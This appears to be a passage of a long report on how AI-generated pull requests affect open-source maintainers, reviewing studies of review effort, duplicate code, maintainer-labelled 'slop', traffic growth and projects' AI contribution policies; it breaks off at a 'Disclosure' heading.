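To review the three-line calendar fix, a maintainer mainly has to check that `read_date` accepts the dates found in imported files. The forty-line patch raises many more questions. `parse_due_date` reads "5/3/26" as 5 March if it tries day-first formats before month-first ones, and as 3 May otherwise. Somebody also has to decide how to handle blank dates, and find out whether any users import past events on purpose to keep a record of them. Passing tests don't settle these questions unless someone has written a test for each.

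Even before language models wrote code, the hardest part of reviewing a change was understanding it. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 Microsoft developers review code, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers. Finding defects was the most common reason for doing reviews, but few of the comments concerned defects, and those mostly pointed out small logic errors. Reviewers struggled most to understand the change and its context, and their tools did little to help.

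Reviewers can't safely skim code that looks like padding, because they can't tell a harmless block from a harmful one without working out what it does. In the stricter check by Goel and colleagues, 89% of the code blocks that the tests didn't need still changed what the program did, a figure that includes blocks matching the developers' version. For example, some raised an error on inputs close to the ones in the bug report, while others hid an error that the program would have raised.

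Asking the contributor to remove a doubtful block doesn't avoid the work either. It adds a round of discussion, and the maintainer still has to check that nothing else in the patch relied on the block.

### The original is outside the diff

The calendar patch changes only the importer, so the diff doesn't show that the project already has `read_date`. A maintainer has to remember the function or think to search for it, and a search for "parse" or "due_date" might not find it.

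Choosing a reviewer who knows the changed files may not help. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) reports that Google's review tool favours people who have recently edited or reviewed the files in a change. That is a sensible way to find someone who understands the importer, but the person who wrote `read_date` may never have worked on the importer. In a small open-source project, one maintainer may know both parts of the program, but that becomes less likely as the project grows.

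In LeadDev's *AI code is correct and still costs you more* (2026), Annie Vella, an engineer at Westpac New Zealand, points out that human programmers also rewrite utilities they didn't know existed, but that they can ask their colleagues.

Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, measured how often reviewers point to existing code that a pull request doesn't touch. A program took the names in 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests, from 2,034 GitHub projects, and looked them up in each project as it stood before the change. It found that 6.5% of the comments named something that already existed elsewhere in the project. For instance, a reviewer of a documentation change to Phoenix suggested giving more prominence to `async_evaluate_dataframe`, a function defined in a file outside the pull request.

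Comments that named outside code were more common in larger projects. For each tenfold increase in the number of code files, the odds that a comment did so rose by a factor of 1.35. For example, if the share was 6.5% in a project with 300 files, we would expect about 8.6% in one with 3,000. Farrag estimated the rate of accidental matches at each project size and found that they didn't explain the increase, even though larger projects contain more names that could match by accident. Most of the increase occurred between small and mid-sized projects, and the estimates for very large ones are imprecise.

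The 6.5% does not measure how often code is duplicated. Many of these comments may concern naming conventions or where new code belongs, and the program misses comments like "don't we have something for this already?" that don't name the function. More importantly, reviewers can only point to code they know about, so the figure leaves out duplicates they didn't notice.

### Change size, review time and defects

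Reviewers at Google take longer to respond to large changes. Sadowski and colleagues analysed about nine million changes that its developers made between 2014 and 2016. The median wait for a first response was under an hour for small changes and about five hours for very large ones. Most changes were small, with a median of 24 modified lines.

The average number of comments rose with the size of the change, to a peak of 12.5 for changes of about 1,250 lines, or one comment per hundred lines. Beyond that size, many changes were automatically generated code or large deletions, which need less discussion. Even very large changes had fewer than two reviewers on average, so the extra reading mostly falls on one person. Sadowski and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which reviewers made fewer useful comments as changes grew, so a long patch may get a worse review as well as a slower one.

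On GitHub, however, small pull requests don't seem to merge faster. In *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?*, Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi (2022) expected a moderate correlation between size and time to merge, but found no relationship in 845,316 pull requests to 100 popular projects. They also found none in 401,790 reviews from two other platforms. The industry's advice to keep changes small to speed up merging therefore has less support than its popularity suggests.

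Long patches could still be hard to review despite this result, because time to merge includes waiting as well as reading. A pull request may wait two weeks for a maintainer and then take ten minutes to read. A maintainer can also merge a thousand lines quickly by reading them carelessly. And the measure excludes pull requests that never merged.

Size also helps predict defects. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (2013) used features such as the number of added lines and the developer's experience to predict which changes to eleven projects would introduce defects. The models classified 68% of changes correctly on average and identified 64% of the changes that caused defects. Reviewers who followed the models' priorities would find 35% of those changes with 20% of the effort needed to inspect everything, compared with roughly 20% if they chose changes at random.

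These models combine several features, so the figures don't show how much of the risk comes from length. Hard tasks tend to need more code and are also easier to get wrong. A simple fix padded to forty lines is probably less risky than a difficult forty-line fix, although each added line could contain a mistake.

### AI-written changes at one large company

*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of how people review AI-generated and human-written code. It covers 3.52 million changes submitted at one company between April 2025 and April 2026. The paper doesn't name the company, but the researchers work at Google. The company's editing tools record whether a person typed each piece of code or an AI tool generated it, so the researchers didn't rely on voluntary labels from contributors. AI tools here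 include autocompletion as well as agents.

The detailed comparisons cover changes in C++, a language that programmers often use when speed matters. In this table, a ratio of 1 means no difference between AI-generated and human-written changes:

| Outcome | AI-generated relative to human-written |
| --- | --- |
| Review threads that block submission | 1.92 |
| Review comments | 1.39 |
| Rounds of review | 1.24 |
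| Time to merge | 1.19 |
| Build failures | about 1.3 |
| Changes later reverted | about 0.9 |

A blocking thread is a discussion that the author has to resolve before submitting the change. The review ratios are not adjusted for the size of the change, and AI-generated changes were much larger, with a median of 89 changed lines compared with 33 for human-written ones. Reviewers therefore seem to have made fewer comments per line on AI-generated code, so the results don't show that a line from a model is harder to review than a line from a person.

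Adjusting for size would not necessarily give a fairer picture, though. If a model writes 89 lines where 33 would do, the extra lines add to the reviewer's work and should count. The extra length is justified, however, if people use AI for bigger tasks. AI-generated changes did contain a larger share of new code (a median of 83%, against 60%), which suggests that the tasks differed, but Tran and colleagues didn't compare people and models on the same tasks.

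The AI-generated code also made less use of existing libraries. It contained about twice as many loops, and the text of the paper puts its use of standard-library functions 30–40% lower. A table in the same paper gives a ratio of about 0.4, which would mean 60% lower, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Here is a C++ line that uses a library function to check whether any task is overdue:

```cpp
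bool late = std::any_of(tasks.begin(), tasks.end(), is_overdue);
```

A loop that does the same job takes more reading:

```cpp
bool late = false;
for (size_t i = 0; i < tasks.size(); ++i) {
  if (is_overdue(tasks[i])) {
    late = true;
    break;
  }
}
```

A reviewer has to check where the loop starts and stops, what it compares, and whether it should end at the first match. The reviewer could tell most of this from the name of the library function.

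Tran and colleagues suggest that models write such loops because they don't know the company's internal code. That could explain why a model misses an internal library, but it doesn't explain as well why a model avoids the standard library, which appears in a great many public programs. A habit learned in training seems more likely to me, and it could also explain why some agents in RepoReuse rewrote functions they had just read.

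Automatic checks gave more reassuring results, with 6% fewer warnings about correctness and safety for the AI-generated code. Warnings about dead, redundant or unused code were almost equally common in both groups, with a ratio of 0.97. These checks look for things such as unused variables, so they wouldn't usually detect a second date parser. The median AI-generated function was also shorter, at 11 lines compared with 15, so the larger changes didn't come from longer functions.

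The low rate of reverts suggests that the company's tests and reviewers caught most of the serious faults before the code went into use. The higher rate of build failures fits that account. But developers revert code because of obvious problems, so reverts are a poor measure of redundant code, which can work well. The researchers did find a less visible problem. Over the year, computing use grew about 5% more, and memory use about 8% more, for functions written largely by AI than for mostly human-written ones.

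### From a company to volunteer projects

A company can measure things that open-source researchers can't, especially who wrote each part of a change. In this company's results, AI-generated changes took more discussion even though the author and the reviewer were colleagues, both were paid for their time, and the author had a reason to answer every comment.

Volunteer maintainers often can't rely on any of this. A contributor may be a stranger who disappears after the first question, or pastes it into a chatbot and returns the answer unread. The maintainer can also close the pull request, which ends the discussion and leaves few comments to count. So the ratio of 1.92 could be too low for open source if contributors understand less of what they submit, or too high if maintainers reject bad patches at a glance. The company's results also depend on automatic checks and monitoring that few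 volunteer projects could afford.

### Why maintainers reject patches

METR's study is closer to open-source practice. Its four maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Two of them work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed the patches on GitHub without knowing whether an AI or a person had written each one.

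METR also asked how far each patch had come towards being mergeable. Even when it counted every patch above 80% as a success, the models scored about half as well as they did on the automatic tests, so the rejections weren't just over finishing touches.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. GPT-5's patches had more quality problems than those from Anthropic's models. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable patches hardly changed, but many failures shifted from broken code to working code of poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. Some patches also failed to fix the problem or broke other code despite passing the tests. The quality category isn't limited to verbosity, so we can't tell how many patches the maintainers rejected for being too long.

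Some of the study's conditions favored the models. METR removed leftover debugging files before the review and told the maintainers not to object to missing tests. But the maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, which may have made them more cautious.

Rejections of actual pull requests are harder to interpret. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected pull requests by agents, from projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks). They found the following reasons:

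| Reason for rejection | Share |
| --- | --- |
| The code failed its checks or tests, or a reviewer found that it didn't work | 35.7% |
| Events around the pull request, such as inactivity or a competing pull request | 31.2% |
| No visible reason | 33.1% |

Peralta and colleagues conclude that rejection rates overstate how often agents fail. That is fair for broken code, but their definition of failure largely excludes duplicate and unnecessary code. A working patch with a duplicate parser and twelve unrequested lines wouldn't count as a failure, and if the maintainer closed it without comment, it would go in the last row.

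Researchers who did look for size as a reason for rejection seldom found it. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) examined 545 rejected pull requests by agents and 109 by people. It classed eight of the agents' pull requests (1.5%), seven of them by Claude Code, as rejected mainly for being too large to review, and none of the people's. The difference could easily be chance, because at the same 1.5% rate a sample of 109 would contain none about a fifth of the time. Kudrjavets and colleagues cite a finding that size accounted for 0.3% of rejections of human patches to Eclipse and Mozilla.

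In the study by Nakashima and colleagues, 69% of the agents' rejected pull requests came with no explanation, as did 62% of the people's. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) classified 600 rejected pull requests written by agents and found that reviewers had abandoned 38% of them. It also lists large or unwanted features among the common patterns in the pull requests that did get a review. A maintainer who opens a huge diff and gives up has little reason to write down why, so the recorded reasons probably understate the effect of size, though they don't show by how much.

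The contributor of one of the oversized pull requests withdrew it with the comment "Apologies for the large PR. I'll break this down into several smaller ones." Smaller pull requests are easier to understand, and they make it easier to reject any unnecessary parts separately. Yet the maintainer may have just as many lines to read in total, and Kudrjavets and colleagues found no sign that smaller pull requests are merged faster. Splitting the work also does not remove any duplicate code it contains.

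In another of these cases, a less patient project owner closed a pull request written with Claude Code and gave it the label "SLOP", which was created to mark low-value AI contributions.

### Do reviewers lower their guard?

Reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests are mostly polite. Huang and colleagues used a language model to detect emotions in review comments from their wider sample of Python projects. Neutral comments were the most common on both agents' and people's pull requests. Comments on agents' pull requests scored higher for neutrality, joy and sadness, while those on people's scored higher for anger, disgust, fear and surprise.

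Huang and colleagues think reviewers may be less vigilant because the code looks plausible and passes its tests, so they check that it works but not whether the project already has code that does the same thing. This explanation is reasonable, but the researchers didn't test it. They acknowledge that their emotion model, which learned from general English, may misread technical remarks. A reviewer can also point out a duplicate in a neutral tone, or see no point in getting angry at a program. A maintainer who closes a bad pull request without commenting leaves no text to analyse.

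Some pull requests from agents seem to get very little review. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 9.6% of agents' pull requests merged within two minutes without any recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of people's. In the sample that Peralta and colleagues read, 79% of the merged pull requests showed no sign that a reviewer had asked for changes or made any.

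A fast merge can still follow a careful review, because the person who started the agent may have read the code before opening the pull request. In the first of these studies, project owners and members started at least 43.8% of the agents' pull requests, compared with 27.8% of those written by people. They could be approving code they had already checked or code that nobody had checked.

Other evidence doesn't suggest that reviewers pay less attention to agents' code. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents' merged pull requests received more comments than people's and were merged sooner, but the differences were negligible. Farrag found that reviewers mentioned existing code about as often when reviewing agents' work as when reviewing people's, and very slightly more often for agents. We might expect fewer mentions for agents if plausible code stopped reviewers from thinking about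 the rest of the project. But agents may give reviewers more duplicates to point out, in which case reviewers could still be missing a larger share of them.

Tran and colleagues looked for fatigue and misplaced trust more directly. They found no clear correlation between a review's length or number of rounds and how much inefficient AI-generated code remained afterward. They take this to mean that reviewers struggle to spot such code however long the review lasts. The time a review stays open is a crude measure of attention, but the result fits the calendar example, where a maintainer could study all forty-one changed lines for an hour and still not learn that `read_date` exists.

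## How heavy is the load on open-source maintainers?

The load seems heavy in a small number of popular projects and much lighter elsewhere. When pull requests are unsolicited, the load comes mainly from their number, not their length. Half of the pull requests maintainers have labelled as AI slop add 33 lines or fewer. Estimates of how common such pull requests are vary greatly, partly because maintainers close many bad ones without labelling them.

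### Pull requests that maintainers labelled as slop

Some maintainers mark low-value pull requests that they attribute to AI by adding a label such as "slop" or putting the word in the title. For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched for these marks in all pull requests up to the end of July 2026 in 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects. A pull request matched if its title contained "slop", "ai junk" or "ai spam", or if it had a label such as "ai-spam" or "rejected ai". Raskin removed 173 of the 1,959 matches by hand, for example where "slop" meant something else, which left 1,786.

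The earliest dates from July 2024, and for about a year there were never more than five a month. The count reached 50 in October 2025, 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May. It was 327 in June and 335 in July, when the data end, so it may have levelled off.

Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any flagged pull requests, and half of those projects had fewer than five. Hugging Face's Transformers, a library for running AI models, had 454, and Click, a Python library for building command-line programs, had 291. Together, these two projects account for 42% of the total. The flagged pull requests came from 1,074 accounts. Most opened only one, but one account opened 52.

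Of the flagged pull requests, 97.9% were closed without being merged, half of them within about six and a half hours. Maintainers closed about nine tenths of these, and bots or the contributors closed the rest. Maintainers merged only 11 of the flagged pull requests. Raskin and colleagues compare this with a study of 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools, in which about 85% were merged.

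Most of these pull requests are small, which is the most important result for the complaint about oversized patches. The median one adds 33 lines, deletes 2 and changes two files. The older study found the same median number of changed files. The forty-line calendar patch, with 41 changed lines, would be close to the median of 37. One in twenty flagged pull requests adds more than 1,258 lines, and a few gigantic ones raise the average to 1,414.

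A small pull request can still be unnecessary or repeat existing code, so a length limit low enough to keep out slop would also block many ordinary bug fixes.

### The reasons maintainers gave

Raskin and colleagues read the discussion under each pull request that was still online and sorted the maintainers' reasons for flagging or closing it into categories. A pull request could have several reasons. These are the most common ones, along with size:

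| Maintainer's reason | All projects | Without Transformers and Click |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None given | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| The change made no sense | 122 | 99 |
| It looked AI-generated | 117 | 79 |
| The change was pointless | 92 | 73 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 87 |
| The author's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicated another open pull request | 76 | 48 |
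| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
| Didn't fix the problem | 64 | 56 |
| Unreasonable size | 37 | 33 |

Size was a stated reason for about 2% of the pull requests. Complaints about long patches were even rarer, because that 2% includes changes that maintainers considered too small.

None of the categories covers code that rewrites a function the project already has. The 76 duplicates repeated another open pull request rather than existing code. Some complaints about repeated code may be among the 36 pull requests that maintainers criticised for poor code or tests, but they can't have been common. Reviewers may also have missed some repeated code, since a duplicate is easy to miss when the original is outside the diff.

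Maintainers objected much more often that the project didn't need the change at all. They rejected 92 changes as pointless, such as edits to code that the project was already phasing out, and another 46 as speculative, because the problem never occurs in practice or nobody had discussed the feature. The calendar patch is different because its padding surrounds a fix that the project does need.

Maintainers gave no reason for 439 of the pull requests, which is about a quarter, although Raskin and colleagues write that they gave none for most. More than three quarters of the 439 came from Transformers and Click. The code may well have been too long or repetitive in the 439, and in the 117 where the maintainer said only that it looked AI-generated. Maintainers don't need to check for those problems once they have decided to reject a pull request.

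### Why the count is a lower bound

The search found only pull requests with particular words in the title or label. It missed any that a maintainer closed silently or marked as "invalid", and any that somebody deleted. Seven pull requests in the collection disappeared between the search and the reading. Raskin and colleagues can't estimate how many they missed, so they treat their count of 1,786 as a minimum.

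The count is a minimum for what maintainers regard as slop, which isn't quite the same as bad AI-generated code, because a maintainer can mistake a beginner's clumsy work for a model's. Contributors protested in only 4.1% of cases, but some may have seen little point in arguing after a rejection. Part of the growth may also reflect the spread of the phrase "AI slop", which gave maintainers a name for pull requests they used to close without comment.

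### What maintainers estimate

Surveys can cover pull requests that nobody labelled, though they rely on people's impressions. According to the Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, from October 2026, 59% of maintainers have seen contributions grow since generative AI took off, and they estimate that 25% of incoming pull requests are slop. On large projects, the figures are 69% and 31%.

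Carter, the foundation's head of research, writes in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* that in large projects, those with more than 50 contributors, burnout has replaced code quality as maintainers' main worry, and 64% of maintainers say AI-assisted contributions have lengthened reviews. A bigger team evidently doesn't make up for the extra attention a well-known project attracts.

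*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the sample was only 234 people, including contributors as well as maintainers, so the results for large projects depend on even fewer. The Linux Foundation let any contributor or maintainer take part and offered them a discount on its training courses, so people with strong feelings about AI may be overrepresented. It is also unclear what respondents were estimating. The foundation describes the 25% as low-quality AI-generated submissions, while Zorz describes it as changes that are "low quality or AI-generated", which could include good work.

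In the same survey, respondents who use AI said that it roughly halves the time they spend writing code and cuts reviewing time by more than 40%. Three quarters of maintainers use it to help vet contributions, for instance by summarising a change. These savings are also self-reported, and they are hard to reconcile with the longer reviews on large projects, unless maintainers save time on each piece of work but receive much more work.

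### Traffic in 294 projects

Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, measured traffic directly. Their title compares the flood of contributions to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone sends a website so many requests that it stops working. They collected 1.2 million pull requests from 2023 to 2025, to 294 active projects with at least 5,000 stars, and removed accounts that were recognisably bots. A statistical model learned the pattern of 2023 and 2024 and forecast 2025 as if nothing had changed. The researchers then compared the forecast with what happened:

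| Contributors | Extra pull requests per week | Change in number | Change in share merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 520 | +6.8% | −1.1% |
| Recurring | 497 | +6.9% | −3.5% |
| One-time | 25 | +5.8% | −18.2% |

Maintainers merged roughly 41% of pull requests from one-time contributors (people who submitted exactly one pull request or issue to a project), compared with a forecast of roughly 50%. This is the clearest sign of declining quality in the study, although the merge rate would also have dropped if maintainers had become suspicious of strangers.

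However, one-time contributors account for only about 5% of the increase. They submitted 25 extra pull requests a week across 294 projects, or about one per project every twelve weeks. The rest of the increase came from recurring contributors. Some of them may repeatedly send slop, since anyone who submits two bad pull requests to a project counts as recurring, but many are presumably regular developers who produce more with AI.

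A single project can also greatly affect the total. Kibana, a data visualisation program from the company Elastic, averaged 364 pull requests a week in 2024 and 545 in 2025. That rise of 181 is equivalent to more than a third of the 520. If Elastic's own employees wrote many of the extra pull requests, the rise added little to the work of volunteers.

The method can't establish that AI caused the change, because the researchers couldn't see who used it and had no comparison group of unaffected projects. When they repeated the analysis as if the change had come in January 2024, they found no false effect for pull requests, which is reassuring, but found one for issues. The results for merged shares are also hard to reconcile, because the overall fall is smaller than the fall in either group. This may be because the model forecast each series separately.

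Even so, these figures make it unlikely that slop had reached a quarter of pull requests in such projects by the end of 2025. If it had, the merged share would have fallen by about a quarter, because maintainers almost never merge slop, yet that share hardly moved. Slop could have become much more common in 2026, when most of the labelled pull requests appeared. But the 335 that maintainers labelled in July, across 10,000 projects, equal less than 1% of the pull requests that these 294 projects had per month in 2025. The true share of slop is probably well above the labelled share and may be well below the survey respondents' estimates.

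### Who does the extra reviewing

If newcomers write more code, experienced developers have more to review. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) looked for this shift following GitHub's introduction of Copilot in June 2021. They studied open-source projects owned by Microsoft, whose employees were among the few people with early access.

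At first, Copilot officially supported only five languages, including Python and JavaScript. Xu and colleagues compared 1,660 projects in those languages with 1,095 in others, such as Java and C++, from July 2020 to July 2022. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

```
effect = (after − before, supported languages) − (after − before, other languages)
```

With made-up numbers, if reviews rose by 12% in the supported languages and by 5% in the others, the estimated effect of Copilot would be about 7%. Subtracting the 5% removes the effect of anything that influenced all the projects equally, such as the pandemic.

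The study also followed 1,699 individual contributors in the same way, classing the 25% with the most commits before Copilot as core developers. After Copilot arrived, core developers reviewed 6.5% more pull requests but made 19% fewer commits of their own. Among the least active contributors, commits rose by 43.5% and pull requests by 17.7%. Pull requests also needed slightly more rework, with 2.4% more commits added after submission.

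The 19% fall may be partly an artefact of how core developers were chosen. Developers who happened to have a busy year before Copilot were likely to land in the top quarter and then slow down anyway, while those who had made almost no commits had little room to decline. Comparing core developers across languages could correct for this, but the model Xu and colleagues describe doesn't include a separate trend for core developers in the other languages. The rise in reviewing is harder to explain this way, because people who become less active would normally review less as well.

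The study is also a poor guide to the size of the effect today. The first Copilot suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed and couldn't produce a whole pull request. Many of the people involved were paid employees, and the researchers couldn't tell who used the tool. Still, even this modest assistance seems to have moved some work from writing code to checking it.

### Cheap to submit, expensive to judge

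The time it takes to write a patch used to limit how many a maintainer received. Agents have largely removed that limit, while somebody still has to judge each patch. An illustrative calculation shows how the balance changes. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that a contributor needs two hours to write a patch by hand, or five minutes to have an agent write and submit it. The maintainer needs ten minutes to understand the problem and decide whether the project wants the change, plus half a minute for each changed line:

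```
review time = pull requests × (10 minutes + 0.5 minutes × lines in each)
```

| | Pull requests per week | Lines in each | Contributors' time | Maintainer's time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By hand | 10 | 20 | 20 hours | 3 h 20 min |
| With an agent, longer | 10 | 40 | 50 min | 5 h |
| With an agent, more of them | 20 | 20 | 1 h 40 min | 6 h 40 min |
| With an agent, both | 20 | 40 | 1 h 40 min | 10 h |

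When contributors write code by hand, they spend six minutes for every minute the maintainer spends. In the last row, that ratio is reversed. Doubling the number of pull requests also adds more work than doubling their length, because each new one takes the maintainer ten minutes before they read any code. If AI tools cut reviewing time by 40%, as the survey respondents claim, the maintainer in the third row would still need four hours, more than before.

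Developers describe a similar imbalance. In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) analysed 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts, collected in September 2025 from discussions that contained the phrase "AI slop". One developer said their team, apparently at a company, received 30 pull requests a day and had six reviewers. If each pull request took twenty minutes to review, every reviewer would spend an hour and forty minutes a day on them. Other developers complained that they were the first to read the code they reviewed, so they were doing the contributor's job.

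The search for the phrase "AI slop" mostly found people who were already annoyed, and it missed anyone who was happy with AI-written code or criticised it in other words. Baltes and colleagues therefore don't claim that the themes are equally common among developers in general.

*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026), by the same researchers, argues that the situation is a tragedy of the commons, an idea the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968 with the example of a shared pasture. Each herder gains the full value of an extra cow, but all the herders share the loss of the grass it eats, so they keep adding cows until the pasture is ruined. In software, the shared resource is reviewers' time. A contributor gains a merged change or a busier profile, while the project's reviewers have to do the checking.

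The comparison helps explain why pleas for restraint may fail, since a contributor who holds back saves the maintainer only a few minutes while others continue. But Hardin's herders depend on the pasture they are destroying, while someone who sends one pull request and leaves may never use the project. In that respect, slop is more like pollution, where the harm falls on other people. Unlike the herders, maintainers can also restrict access by closing a project to outside contributions, although this shuts out good contributors too.

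Good contributions also add to maintainers' load. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for security reports in January 2026 after a flood of baseless AI-generated ones. Zorz reports that by April the project's leader, Daniel Stenberg, was saying that the slop had stopped and that good reports, nearly all written with AI, kept increasing. In October, Stenberg reported that accurate reports were still arriving in large numbers and often ran to hundreds of repetitive lines. Better models had solved the problem of false reports, but people still had to read the accurate ones. Baltes and colleagues point out that total review time grows with the number of contributions as long as a person has to check any part of each one.

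### Why people submit them

Many maintainers think contributors want something to show employers. GitHub displays each user's activity on a public profile, and recruiters sometimes look there for candidates. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, describes an account that had been almost inactive since 2018 and then sent three pull requests correcting spelling and grammar in code comments. Claude had made the corrections, which were right. Neil, who maintains the project, suspected that the pull requests were meant more to fill out the contributor's profile than to improve the software, and closed all three without comment.

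These pull requests were tiny, correct and free of duplication, so a check for size or reuse would not have flagged them. Neil objected to spending time on changes that barely improved the project, and he didn't want to encourage more.

The developers and mentors whose posts Afroz and colleagues collected give similar explanations, and one also suspected that people were building realistic profiles so they could later slip malicious code into software. Bug bounties, which pay for reports of security flaws, add a financial motive. Incentives and other structural causes were the most common theme in the posts that Baltes and colleagues analysed, appearing in 256 of the 978 posts that fitted any theme. That theme also includes pressure from employers to cut costs.

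However, these are other people's beliefs about the contributors, and none of these studies asked those whose pull requests maintainers had flagged. The behaviour in Raskin's collection fits several motives. Two thirds of the flagged pull requests were linked to an issue, so many contributors were at least responding to a reported problem. Most accounts had only one flagged pull request, which is fewer than we might expect from people mass-producing them, though the same accounts may have sent others to projects that don't use the label. Maintainers complained of open misuse, such as advertising a service or trying out an AI tool on someone else's project, in only 13 cases. Raskin and colleagues suggest that some contributors were curious about what their agents could do, or wanted to help but did it badly.

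Sincere beginners are a different problem. Maintainers used to accept that a newcomer's first patches would take more time than they saved, because the mistakes showed what the person had misunderstood and some newcomers stayed with the project. One mentor quoted by Afroz and colleagues says AI now hides these misunderstandings. When a reviewer explains an error, the newcomer may learn from the explanation or may only paste it into a model.

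### Size, duplication and number

Maintainers don't read every line they receive. They can reject an unexplained 5,000-line change from a stranger after a glance, perhaps faster than a plausible 30-line change, so the load from this kind of contribution depends mostly on how many arrive. If maintainers did read every line, size would matter far more than number. The 1,786 flagged pull requests add about 2.5 million lines, and the smaller half add at most 33 lines each, or about 29,000 altogether, which is only about 1% of the total.

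The duplication that maintainers report also results largely from the number of people submitting work. Besides the 76 pull requests that repeated another open one, 18 addressed a problem that the project had already fixed. In 2026, members of the Linux kernel's security list also received duplicate reports, because different people ran the same AI tools and reported the same bugs. As more people point similar agents at a project's list of issues, they will duplicate each other's work more often, even if every patch is short and reuses the project's functions properly.

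Size and repeated code probably add more work when maintainers take a pull request seriously, because they then review it in full. These pull requests often come from regular contributors, who were responsible for nearly all of the growth that Afroz and colleagues measured. At the company that Tran and colleagues studied, where somebody had to review every change, AI-generated changes were much longer and took more discussion. None of the open-source studies timed reviewers or separated the work caused by long patches from the work caused by having many patches, so we can only guess what percentage each contributes.

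Better patches would therefore reduce only part of the load. A model that always wrote the three-line calendar fix would save the maintainer from checking a second date parser. But if ten people asked it to fix the same bug and each opened a pull request, the maintainer would still have nine duplicates to close.

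## What rules have projects set for AI-assisted contributions?

Some projects refuse AI-generated code altogether, while others accept it if a person discloses it, understands it and answers for it. Most of the rules are meant to save reviewers' time, avoid copyright trouble or keep review useful for teaching newcomers. A few mention the size of a change, but code that repeats existing functions hardly comes up. The forty-line calendar patch would fare differently under each kind of rule:

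| Rule | Main problem it addresses | Effect on the calendar patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI-generated code | Review time, copyright | The maintainer can close it unread, but only after learning or guessing that AI wrote it |
| Disclose AI use | Review time | The maintainer knows to look harder, but not where |
| Understand the code and answer for it | Review time | The contributor should notice the twelve unrequested lines, but may still not know about `read_date` |
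| Write the description yourself | Review time, teaching | The contributor has to explain why the importer now skips past events |
| No AI on beginners' tasks | Teaching | None, unless the project had set the bug aside for beginners |

### Outright bans

On 11 November 2026, Open Source Says No, a public catalogue of AI policies, listed 22 projects with bans. It quotes each policy and gives the date it was last checked. Contributions to the browser engine Servo "must not include content generated by large language models" (October 2026). Redox OS, an operating system, "does not accept contributions generated by LLMs" (October 2026). Immich, a program for storing photos and videos, phrases its rule as a request: "We ask you not to open PRs generated with an LLM" (November 2026).

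The bans differ in scope. The developers of pdfcpu, a tool for PDF files, refuse only work that AI tools "created substantially". The owner of stb, a set of C and C++ libraries, won't even accept a bug report that AI has analysed. The ban at Meilisearch, a search engine, also covers tests, descriptions and comments, but applies only to "external contributions".

Projects also differ in their reasons for restricting AI-generated code. QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, declines anything "believed to include or derive from AI generated content" and publishes that rule on a page about where code comes from. Developers of the video game Veloren presume that such content is "tainted". Both teams worry that a model may reproduce somebody else's code and that nobody knows for certain who owns its output. Because these concerns are unrelated to bloat, a ban based on them would exclude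 an AI-written three-line calendar fix as well as the forty-line patch.

Other bans are about workload. The owner of a popular list of add-ons for Claude stopped accepting AI-generated pull requests "due to the influx of PRs". Creative Commons' *Avoiding generative AI development tools* (2025) lists inefficiency and slop among the reasons for refusing AI-generated submissions until further notice. SciActive, a group of open-source projects that accepts only human work, has the policy closest to the complaint about redundant code. Its maintainers argue that AI-generated material tends to clash with a project's existing practices, and that enough of it will obscure the original design. In the experiments on imitation, agents mostly followed the conventions of closely related code, which suggests that the maintainers are only partly right.

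Codeberg, a nonprofit alternative to GitHub, restricts whole projects. In July 2026 its members voted 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions, to prohibit what it calls "vibe-coded projects". The ban covers projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools (OMG! Ubuntu, 2026). One reason was the cost of storage. AI-written projects were using up space, and a drive that cost Codeberg about €700 a few years ago now costs €3,700. Another was the unsettled copyright status of AI-generated code, according to Linuxiac's *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI*. In August, SourceHut (2026), a smaller hosting site, decided to change its terms after a discussion in which its users disagreed.

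These terms do little to help a maintainer who has to review a bad pull request. A mostly human-written project on Codeberg may accept AI-generated patches, and it will keep receiving them unless it has its own ban, as the programming language Zig does. Codeberg also has to decide what "mostly" means when people have reworked a model's code. Ronacher (2026), in *Codeberg Divides*, accepts that Codeberg can set whatever terms it likes, but wants a host to be predictable and reasonably neutral about the software it stores. He thinks a democratic host without a clear constitution can be worse at this than a company.

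### Disclosure

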